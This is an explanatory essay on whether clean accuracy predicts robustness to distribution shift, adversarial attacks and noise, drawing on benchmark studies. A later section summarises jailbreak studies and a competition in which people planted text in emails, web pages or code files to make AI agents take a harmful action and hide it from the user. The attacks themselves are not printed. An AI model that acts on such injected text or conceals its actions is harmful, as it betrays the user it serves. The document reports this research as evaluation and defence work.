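If a reversal requires a shortcut to fail, a benchmark in which the shortcuts keep working will never show one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, criticize tests of domain generalization, the ability to perform well on data from a new source, for this flaw. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every pattern in the training data, including shortcuts, still does well on the shifted data. In the camel example, a benchmark would be misspecified if the background still indicated the right answer in 85% of the new pictures.

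They audited the leading datasets for this kind of test and found that most still show a linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on changed data. They recommend using benchmarks without this relationship and looking for data from natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

This is a strong objection to using those benchmarks as proof that models ignore shortcuts, but a weaker one to using them for forecasts. If a hospital's new scanner leaves all the old shortcuts intact, a benchmark that also leaves its shortcuts intact is a fair guide to how a model will perform there. Researchers who select benchmarks because they lack a linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on changed data also can't use them to estimate how often that relationship occurs.

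A linear trend across all the data can also hide subsets where the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for the set of examples, of a given size, on which clean and shifted accuracy had the most negative correlation, and checked the result on models that the search hadn't used. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

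| Shifted data | All examples | Subset with reversal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Everyday objects, new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife cameras, new place | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
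| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation between clean and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays but −0.60 on the 55,000 that the search selected. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so the search was not just picking out hard cases. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, or an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

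However, the search selected these examples because they reversed the ranking, and a hospital can't select examples that way before it knows the right answers. Patient records describe the X-ray subset only loosely. For example, 68% of the subset had findings in one pleural category, compared with 61% overall. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of pooling different kinds of examples. In the published version, they wrote that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better because the share of affected examples ranges from 6% to 77%.

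### From ImageNet to practical tasks

Developers often choose a network by its ImageNet score and then retrain it for their own task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested this practice on 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%. They retrained each network on six datasets collected for practical purposes and tuned the training extensively. The table covers the networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the number of points gained on each practical task, scored from 0 to 100, for each extra ImageNet point.

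| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

For the eye disease task, a network ten points better on ImageNet would gain about a tenth of a point.

The networks still had room to improve on the eye images, so a performance ceiling doesn't explain why higher ImageNet accuracy didn't help. With larger pictures, more varied alterations of the training images and extra data, ResNet-50, an older network, scored 0.896 on the competition's measure of agreement with the official grades, where 1 is perfect. ResNet-152, which is more accurate on ImageNet, scored 0.890 with the same changes. The winning competition entry scored 0.936.

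Earlier work had found consistent gains on datasets that, like ImageNet, were gathered from the web. Fang and colleagues therefore suggest that ImageNet scores predict performance on other web pictures better than on images from clinics or satellites. The ImageNot experiment, which also used web pictures, would fit this explanation.

The retrained networks saw examples of the new task, usually with new categories. Miller and colleagues tested trained models on changed data without retraining them, so this isn't a direct exception to the line. But someone buying a model often has only the public score, and an ImageNet score doesn't measure clean accuracy on eye images.

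### A line made by broken models

A strong correlation can be misleading. In *Data Curation Matters* (2025), Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues trained 934 model configurations on census data from California to predict whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on other states and Puerto Rico. They also turned each row of the data into a sentence, had a language model convert the sentence into a list of numbers, and trained the same configurations on those numbers.

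Many models in the second group gave the same answer for everybody. Such a model's accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of Californians and 90% of Puerto Ricans earned less than the threshold. Every model that always answered "less" would then be 60% accurate in California and 90% accurate in Puerto Rico. On a graph of one accuracy against the other, these models would all fall on one point, and a line drawn through that point and the remaining models could fit well even if the remaining models showed no trend.

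In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, 61.58% of the configurations failed in this way, yet the fit looked better than it did for the models trained on the original table. Because most people in Puerto Rico fell below the threshold, the broken models seemed to be among the most accurate there. A score that accounts for both kinds of answer reduced the problem but still gave false correlations. Anyone relying on a fitted line should therefore check the models' predictions.

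### Language models

For language models, "the same source as the training data" is only loosely defined, and a test meant to be shifted may be more familiar to a model than one meant to be clean. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with models trained on both pictures and text. They tested these models, without further training, on the examples that had reversed the ranking of ordinary classifiers, and found no reversal. Correlations in the five datasets they list ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. But they don't count this as evidence of robustness. Both sets of pictures may have been new to the models, or the models may have trained on both, since many of the datasets are public.

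Evaluators can get around the problem by writing new questions after a model's training has ended, or by rewording old ones and changing their names and numbers. Suppose a model gets 90% of the old questions right and 80% of the new. It may have memorised old answers, or the new questions may be harder, as the pictures in a rebuilt test set can be. Comparing several models helps to separate these explanations, because harder questions should lower every model's score, while memorisation should mostly affect the models that trained on the old questions. If the models' ranking changes a lot, the old scores were a poor guide to their ability on that type of question.

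The definition is easier to apply when a developer retrains a language model for a narrow job with known data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts. The test leaves out one dataset at a time, trains on the others, and measures accuracy on the one left out. For a classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, this exposed a gap of 8.4 points that ordinary testing had missed. Of seven standard remedies, the best improved the result by only 0.7 points. One that removes the signals identifying which dataset a prompt came from lowered accuracy by 1.75 points. Those signals probably overlap with the ones the classifier uses to recognize malicious prompts, so removing them makes detection worse.

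When developers train a model to resist shortcuts, the less robust versions can also have higher clean accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two models that answer questions about pictures, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B. As the share of training examples with misleading shortcuts rose, both models got better at handling kinds of shortcuts they hadn't seen in training, but worse at ordinary pictures. Ranking the versions of each model by accuracy on ordinary pictures would put those least able to handle shortcuts first.

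Even a test on different text may miss such failures. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that these tests will catch them. It compares the results of question-answering tests on shifted data with shortcuts already documented in the same kind of model.

### How common reversals are

Defenders of clean accuracy can accept all these cases and still argue that reversals are rare across a broad range of datasets. In their wide comparison, Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off in which more accurate models fitted shortcuts that failed on changed data. The audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues also supports this view, since models with higher clean accuracy tended to do better on changed data in most of the popular datasets. Teney and colleagues summarise a plausible explanation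 by Mania and Sra, who point out that many benchmarks contain only mild shifts, and that a less accurate model seldom gets an example right when a more accurate one gets it wrong. If both are true, the ranking of models should mostly stay the same.

Defenders might add that a pattern isn't much of a shortcut if it still helps on average in the new data. That seems right for forecasting average accuracy, but the pattern can still cause errors for patients in a group where it fails, and the X-ray results suggest that such a group can be large.

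Nobody knows how often reversals happen in deployment. Teney and colleagues say the frequency is hard to estimate, and the broad surveys don't establish it because they sample the datasets that researchers chose to build and the models they chose to keep. On present evidence, it is reasonable to expect the model that does better on the clean test to remain better after a mild change. That expectation should be much weaker if many training labels are wrong or if the training data contain an obvious shortcut that may fail in the new setting.

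A buyer who suspects this can label some of the new data and compare the candidate models directly. Suppose model A scores higher on the clean test but gets 70% of the new cases right, while model B gets 75%. If their errors are independent, about 640 labelled cases are enough to make the five-point difference twice its standard error. Models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so fewer are usually enough.

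## Whether more accurate models are harder to attack

Higher accuracy does not always make a model harder to attack. It is possible to construct a task in which every highly accurate model is easy to attack, though researchers disagree about how closely real tasks resemble it. A link between the two qualities is plausible, since a model that recognizes cats more accurately should be harder to mislead with a few altered pixels. If accurate models were also hard to attack, a buyer could judge both qualities from the clean score and skip most adversarial testing.

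### A task where the two goals conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built such a task from two kinds of features. The right answer y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is very small. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting y, but the average of thousands is very reliable because the noise cancels out.

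With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the sign of the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The same change is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1.

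Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against an attacker with at least this much freedom, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ or more has

robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ, where δ is the error rate on clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%.

The reason is easiest to see if we assume that the average of the weak features is always right before the attack. Consider a classifier that accepts the answer when both kinds of evidence agree, and follows the strong feature in a share s of the cases where they conflict. Before the attack, they conflict only when the strong feature is wrong, which has probability 1 − p, so following it there is always a mistake. After the attack, the weak features are always wrong, and the classifier is right only if the strong feature is right and it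 follows that feature. Therefore

clean accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)s

robust accuracy = ps

Setting (1 − p)s equal to δ gives s = δ/(1 − p), and robust accuracy is then exactly the cap in the theorem. For p = 0.95:

| Share of conflicts in which the classifier follows the strong feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 76 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |

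Each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the cap on robust accuracy by 19 points. The proof shows that classifiers that sometimes go against both kinds of evidence can't exceed this cap either, as long as p is at least one half. It considers only the attack that reverses the weak features, which is enough because an attacker with more options can do at least as much damage. More training data doesn't raise the cap, because the conflict between clean and robust accuracy is in the task itself.

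Ordinary training produces a classifier at the fragile end of this table. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, when the weak features are slightly more informative, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% accuracy under attack. Training on attacked inputs makes the classifier ignore the weak features, and its clean accuracy and its accuracy under attack both equal p.

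Their experiments with CIFAR-10 networks show a similar pattern, though a less extreme one. The ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 92.2%.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network under attack (%) | Attack-trained, clean (%) | Attack-trained, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.0 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
| 4/255 | 0.1 | 86.5 | 57.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 |

The trade-off didn't appear in every case. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 29% to 95%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99.3%. With few training examples, adversarial training could also raise clean accuracy, most clearly on the digits.

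### Whether real images force the trade-off

The theorem shows that a task can contain this conflict, but classifying photographs may not. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the categories are, defining the distance between two pictures as the largest difference at any pixel. The closest two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different categories were 0.212 apart on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change a pixel by at most 0.031. After they removed a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures, the smallest gap in each of four image datasets was between 3 and 36 times the attacker's limit.

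If any two possible pictures from different categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest category has perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes smaller than r. A picture that an attacker has moved by less than r is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer doesn't change.

The task that Tsipras and colleagues built doesn't meet this condition. Its two categories have no gap between them, because its strong feature is sometimes wrong and its bell curves overlap. The attacker can also move each weak feature by the full distance between the two categories' means, which is much more than the usual attack on photographs allows. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic.

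But building their ideal classifier requires learning where every possible picture of a cat lies, which is the difficult part. A classifier based only on the training pictures could still mislabel a new picture of a cat if the nearest training picture was of a dog. Tsipras and colleagues had also allowed that an accurate and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark, but they argued that models might still rely on fragile features and would lose accuracy when training removed those features. The two groups therefore disagree more about whether training can be expected to find a good classifier than about whether one exists.

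Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the obstacle. One attack-trained CIFAR-10 network got 93.5% of its training pictures right under attack but only 43.5% of the test pictures, so its resistance mostly didn't carry over to new pictures. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. With one method of attack training, this raised clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, it added 0.9 points to clean accuracy and 2.4 points to accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy was then 86.4%, still well below the 93.8% from ordinary training.

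Another problem with measuring separation in pixels is that an attack within the usual limit can change what people see in a picture. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled their best network under attack. From this small study, they estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked pictures. Some of the horses, for example, no longer looked like horses. A classifier that chose the nearest category would still label them horses, so it would reach 100% robust accuracy by giving some answers that people think are wrong.

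### What image models show

Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones have tended to be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models by the size of the alteration an attacker needs to force a particular wrong answer. Its fitted curve for the largest change at any pixel is

size of change = [4.3 × ln(1 − accuracy) + 8.5] / 100

This gives a change of about 0.046 at 60% accuracy and about 0.016 at 80%, so a successful attack on the more accurate model needs a change only about a third as large. One explanation in the paper is that accuracy on ImageNet requires sensitivity to fine differences, such as those between breeds of dog, and an attacker can exploit the same sensitivity.

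The current CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench show that clean accuracy is a poor predictor of robustness once developers train for robustness directly. Four models with clean accuracies between 93.68% and 93.79% have robust accuracies of 73.7%, 64.2%, 63.9% and 0.3%.

Among successful attack-trained models, however, accuracy and robustness have risen together because better methods improved both. A 2018 entry has 87.1% clean accuracy and 44.0% accuracy under attack, and the top entry, from 2024, has 93.7% and 73.7%. Someone who plotted only these models might conclude that accuracy brings robustness, but the 18 ordinary ImageNet models show the opposite trend. As with the tissue slides, the direction of the relationship depends on which models the researcher includes.

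The leaderboard also gives some support to the view that plentiful data weaken the trade-off. These three entries use the same network design:

| Training | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| On attacked images, with extra unlabelled pictures (2019) | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| On attacked images, with 20 million synthetic pictures (2023) | 92.4 | 67.3 |

The loss of clean accuracy fell from 5.1 points to 2.3. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) likewise lists additional unlabelled data among the factors that have eased the trade-off. Training methods also changed between 2019 and 2023, so data may not explain all of the improvement. Bunzel gives a higher clean accuracy, 96.0%, for an ordinary network of this design, which would put the remaining loss at 3.6 points.

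Two other entries combine an ordinary network with an attack-trained one. Both reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the ordinary network in the table, and their accuracy under attack is 69.7% and 68.1%. Their clean accuracy is still more than four points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Of the 184 robust models that Bunzel could match with an ordinary model of the same or a similar design, only two had higher clean accuracy than their match, each by about 0.4 points. Robust models also lose more clean accuracy on harder tests such as ImageNet and CIFAR-100.

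So the trade-off has shrunk on the easiest benchmark but remains large elsewhere. *Robust Alignment* (2026) calls it one of the most important flaws of attack training, while noting that some theorists doubt it is unavoidable.

Making models bigger helps, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures, always with attacks during training, and fitted the formula

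loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and loss combines errors on clean and attacked images. E is the part that no increase in size removes. B and E both depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. Using these fits to divide computing power between network size and data, they trained a model with 74% robust accuracy, three points above the previous best.

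The same fits predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, about where Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about a billion times as many as their best model used. They calculate that this would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Better training methods could reduce the computation needed, and the researchers argue that progress will require such methods, not just more scale.

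### Hard questions and jailbreaks

For language models, the early evidence depends on the kind of "adversarial" test. In 2024 Ren and colleagues measured the rank correlation between 26 chat models' general capability and their scores on six such tests. They did the same for 63 adversarially trained image classifiers on two tests, with ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability. Higher scores mean better resistance on every test, so a negative correlation means that more capable models resisted less.

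| Test | Contents | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | Questions that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE | Ordinary questions altered to fool earlier models | 65.5 |
| AdvGLUE++ | The same, with stronger alterations | 45.8 |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts collected from the public | −31.4 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by a language model | −42.8 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks found by computation | −28.4 |
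| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9 |
| PGD | Computed alterations to ImageNet pictures | −41.8 |

Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ANLI was therefore at least as good a measure of general capability as a typical capability test, although it was created as an adversarial test.

Researchers built ANLI and ImageNet-A by adversarial filtering, keeping the examples that an existing model got wrong. A new model's score on such a test is its accuracy on a fixed set of questions. Nobody has searched for that model's own mistakes, and each question has a right answer that a better model can find. Even altering the questions made little difference to the correlation, which Ren and colleagues found was 61.7% for the original questions behind AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ and 65.5% for AdvGLUE. In a live attack, by contrast, the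 attacker chooses the input after seeing how the model behaves, and can look for another mistake if a better model no longer makes the first one.

That explains the result for computed image alterations, where the attack runs afresh on each model. It doesn't explain the jailbreak results, because all three sets of jailbreaks were fixed too. Other researchers had developed those attacks on other models, and Ren and colleagues replayed them. A more likely reason is that a model passes these tests by refusing, which depends heavily on what its developer trained it to refuse. A weak model might also pass because it can't follow a complicated attack or produce anything useful in response.

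The negative correlations for jailbreaks are weak evidence that greater capability makes models easier to jailbreak. With 26 models, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±39% to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only the one for TAP is. The correlations with training compute were weaker still, between −9% and −23%. It is safer to conclude that larger models of that generation were no harder to jailbreak with reused attacks.

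The image result is harder to dismiss because it covers 63 models. But if some of those models were trained against larger attacks than others, that alone could produce such a correlation, because training against larger attacks lowers clean accuracy more.

### A competition between people and agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports newer evidence from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from nine companies. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent was doing a task for a user, and the participant could plant text in one item the agent would read, such as an email, web page or code file. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

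About 3% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in all. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't single out a company whose models they expected to be weak, and most models faced similar numbers of attackers. Even Opus 4.5 had at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had at least one in all 37.

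Dziemian and colleagues compared these rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation between attack success and GPQA score was −0.31 (p = 0.3), so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. Ren and colleagues found the opposite for jailbreaks.

Thirteen models are too few to establish even the direction of the relationship. The correlation of −0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a strong protective effect, no effect, or a mild harmful one. A correlation of that size would need about 41 models to reach the usual threshold for significance. That calculation treats the models as independent, but three of the 13 were Claude models and several others also shared a developer. All 13 were frontier models, and a narrow range of ability makes any relationship harder to detect.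 The GPQA scores came mostly from an outside source, while the competition ran most models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so some scores may describe a more capable setup than the one people attacked.

Comparisons between individual models give mixed evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within the Claude family, the more capable models had lower attack success rates, with 0.5% for Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The more capable of Amazon's two Nova models also had the lower rate. The three Claude models would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and both families would match the expected order one time in twelve. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. Comparisons within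 a family hold some of the developer's methods constant, but they need many more models.

The rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in the world. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text, knew which action they had to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had used. A real attacker would usually have to guess much of this. The organisers had also asked for the companies' extra filters to be turned off. But each attack had only one turn to work, while a real attacker might get several. These conditions applied to every model, so they affect the size of the rates more than the ranking.

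### Differences that capability does not explain

The models differed consistently in how hard they were to attack. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model and replayed them on all 13 models and two more. Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 2.5%, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5, and 1% succeeded on Sonnet 4.5. A test score could in principle predict this ordering, but GPQA Diamond scores predict little of it.

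The replay also changed how some models ranked. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the live competition, had a rate of 45% in the replay, lower than Qwen3 VL's. A ranking from reused attacks is therefore only a rough guide to how models rank against attackers who adapt to each model.

Newer models generally did better. In the replay, attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time, about a third of its predecessor's rate. Claude Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1% came from a different set of reused attacks, so it can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 2.5%. Newer models are both more capable and more heavily trained against such attacks, so these figures don't show whether capability or safety training caused an improvement. To separate the two, a developer would have to give models of different sizes the same safety training and then have people devise new attacks against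 each one.

Comparing a model with and without reasoning can partly substitute for that experiment, because reasoning adds ability while the developer stays the same. Kimi K2's rate in the replay was 35% without reasoning and 30% with it. This is only one pair of models, and the reasoning version had further training, so the small improvement may not come from the reasoning itself.

The Go program KataGo allows a cleaner comparison because its user can make it stronger just by having it search more positions before each move. The extra search stopped only the early version of FAR.AI's attack.

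## Whether adversarial scores predict failures that nobody provoked

Many failures in deployment happen without an attacker, for example when a hospital changes its scanner or fog gets in front of a camera. For image classifiers, most of the evidence suggests that models that resist attacks don't cope better with such changes, which would make attacks a poor test for these failures. Once clean accuracy is known, robust accuracy adds almost nothing to a forecast of shifted accuracy. Its best-supported link is to errors on images with random noise.

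### A comparison of predictors on 172 shifts

The most direct comparison is by Wenzel and colleagues. They took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet and retrained them on 36 smaller image datasets, grouped into ten tasks. The datasets in a task share the same categories, but their pictures come from different sources, such as photographs, paintings and clip art, or simulated scenes from ten models of car. They trained each network on one dataset and tested it on the others in its task, which gave 172 pairs of original and shifted data. They also varied the training settings and the number of examples, which brought the total to more than 31,000 networks.

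For each network, they measured clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and accuracy on images with 17 kinds of artificial corruption. They also measured the probability it assigned to the right answers, its calibration, and how far its predictions differed between groups of images. They computed the rank correlation of each score with shifted accuracy separately for each pair, because pooling the pairs would have mixed easy datasets with hard ones, which can create a trend that no single pair shows. The final figure is an average that weights every task equally, since 90 of the 172 pairs come from the car task.

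Among the scores measured on the original data, clean accuracy was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.49. Accuracy on corrupted images was close at 0.44, and accuracy under attack was a weaker predictor. When the researchers adjusted for clean accuracy, much as effective robustness does, the correlation for corrupted images fell to 0.01, and accuracy under attack also added almost nothing.

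Accuracy on other shifted datasets was a much better predictor. It was the best one before the adjustment, and it still improved the predictions a good deal afterwards. A developer who wants to know how a classifier trained on photographs will do on sketches would therefore learn much more from testing it on paintings and clip art than from attacking the photographs. This comparison covers only six of the ten tasks, because the other four had just one shifted dataset each.

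An average correlation of 0.49 is far below the near-perfect lines that Miller and colleagues found on the rebuilt test sets. The reason is that clean and shifted accuracy were related in four different ways, depending mostly on the task:

- In the two tasks that mix photographs and drawings of many kinds of object, shifted accuracy rose steadily with clean accuracy.
- In the car scenes and the hospital tissue slides, networks with nearly the same clean accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, so the points formed a vertical band.
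- For some pairs of wildlife cameras, shifted accuracy was close to zero whatever the clean accuracy.
- For other pairs of wildlife cameras, the points formed a cloud with no visible trend.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the order of the networks was largely random from one pair to the next. This suggests that the vertical bands don't appear only because the clean test was too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If they did, the good networks should have done best on every shift.

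They also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that together account for many measured scores. Four factors were enough to account for the 16 scores. The first covered accuracy on clean, corrupted and attacked images, along with the probability given to right answers. The second appeared almost only in scores on shifted data. Calibration and differences between groups each had their own factor. The second factor accounted for almost none of the variation in accuracy under attack on the original data, so these attacks did not measure what natural shifts test beyond clean accuracy.

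### Stronger attacks and attack-trained models

An important limit of this result is that the attacks were tiny. Wenzel and colleagues capped the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value) at 0.001 in one test and 0.02 in the other. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing one colour value in one pixel by five of its 255 steps uses nearly all of the larger allowance. None of the networks had been trained against attacks, so they probably differed little in the quality that robust accuracy is supposed to measure. All of them were also pre-trained on ImageNet, and networks with other pre-training might behave differently.

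*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) fills part of this gap. The researchers used attacks of the usual size to test 706 models, most of them trained to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, for example, they allowed an overall change of 0.5, on much smaller pictures. They also tested the models on four natural shifts for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and on 15 kinds of corruption. For most shifts, a linear fit on clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well. Robust accuracy had no evident linear relation to shifted accuracy on CIFAR-10 and only a weak one on ImageNet, which the researchers attributed to different trade-offs between accuracy and robustness.

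The table gives seven of their CIFAR-10 models. Shifted accuracy is an average over natural shifts and corruptions.

| Model | Designed to resist | Clean (%) | Shifted (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARD-Deck | Corruptions | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 |
| AS | Small pixel changes | 95.2 | 79.0 | 69.5 |
| PLAT | Corruptions | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 |
| BDM | Small pixel changes | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 |
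| PORT | Small pixel changes | 87.2 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| StAdv | Spatial distortions | 86.2 | 66.8 | 0.1 |
| FBF | Small pixel changes | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 |

Ranking the models by shifted accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy, except for one swap near the top. A buyer who chose by robust accuracy would take BDM and reject CARD-Deck, which is 7.5 points better on the shifted data. Li and colleagues did not repeat the adjustment for clean accuracy, so this checks only the plain correlation, but it suggests that small attacks were not the only reason for the earlier result.

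Robust accuracy on the original data does predict robust accuracy on shifted data. Under attacks that could change each pixel only by a limited amount, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet when the data shifted. BDM's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% to 44.4%. For most shifts, however, a linear fit to the original robust accuracy explained more than 90% of the variation between models. Someone who expects attacks on images from a new source can therefore use the original robust accuracy to choose a model, but not to estimate how often attacks will fail.

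Li and colleagues note that the most robust models lose the most points of robust accuracy when the data shifts, and conclude that progress on the original test brings diminishing returns. But the losses are similar as a proportion of each model's original robust accuracy. BDM kept 63% of its robust accuracy, and FBF, the least robust of the table's models designed to resist small pixel changes, kept 58%. Some models also departed from the linear trend, including one that lost 46 points of robust accuracy under random noise, when the average loss was 9.

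The researchers extended the line to estimate how accurate a model with perfect robust accuracy on the original data would be after a shift, and got 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. These ceilings are rough guesses about what present methods could reach, because no existing model is close to 100% robust accuracy and, on the shifts where the line fitted poorly, most of the models that strayed from it were the better ones.

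### Random noise and the nearest mistake

There is a good theoretical reason to expect some connection between attacks and accidents. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, treat each possible image as a point in space, with a boundary between the points that a classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. An attacker looks for the shortest path from a picture to that boundary. Random noise moves the picture in a random direction, and the error rate in noise is the share of these moves that cross the boundary. If the boundary is flat, either quantity determines the other:

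distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Here σ is the spread of the noise added to each colour value and μ is the error rate under that noise. The formula multiplies σ by the number of standard deviations between the middle of the bell curve and the point that cuts off a tail of size μ.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of noisy versions of a picture wrong when σ is 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is 2.33 standard deviations away, at a distance of 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so noise of this strength typically moves it by 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54, which is about 24 times as far. The noise is spread over thousands of directions, and very little of it goes towards the boundary, whereas an attacker can move the picture straight there. A classifier that rarely fails in heavy noise can therefore still have an adversarial example very close by, even without an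 oddly shaped boundary.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most pictures, the nearest error an attack could find was at roughly the distance the formula predicted. In one example, noise made a network label a picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, so a noise test that counts only one kind of mistake can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error.

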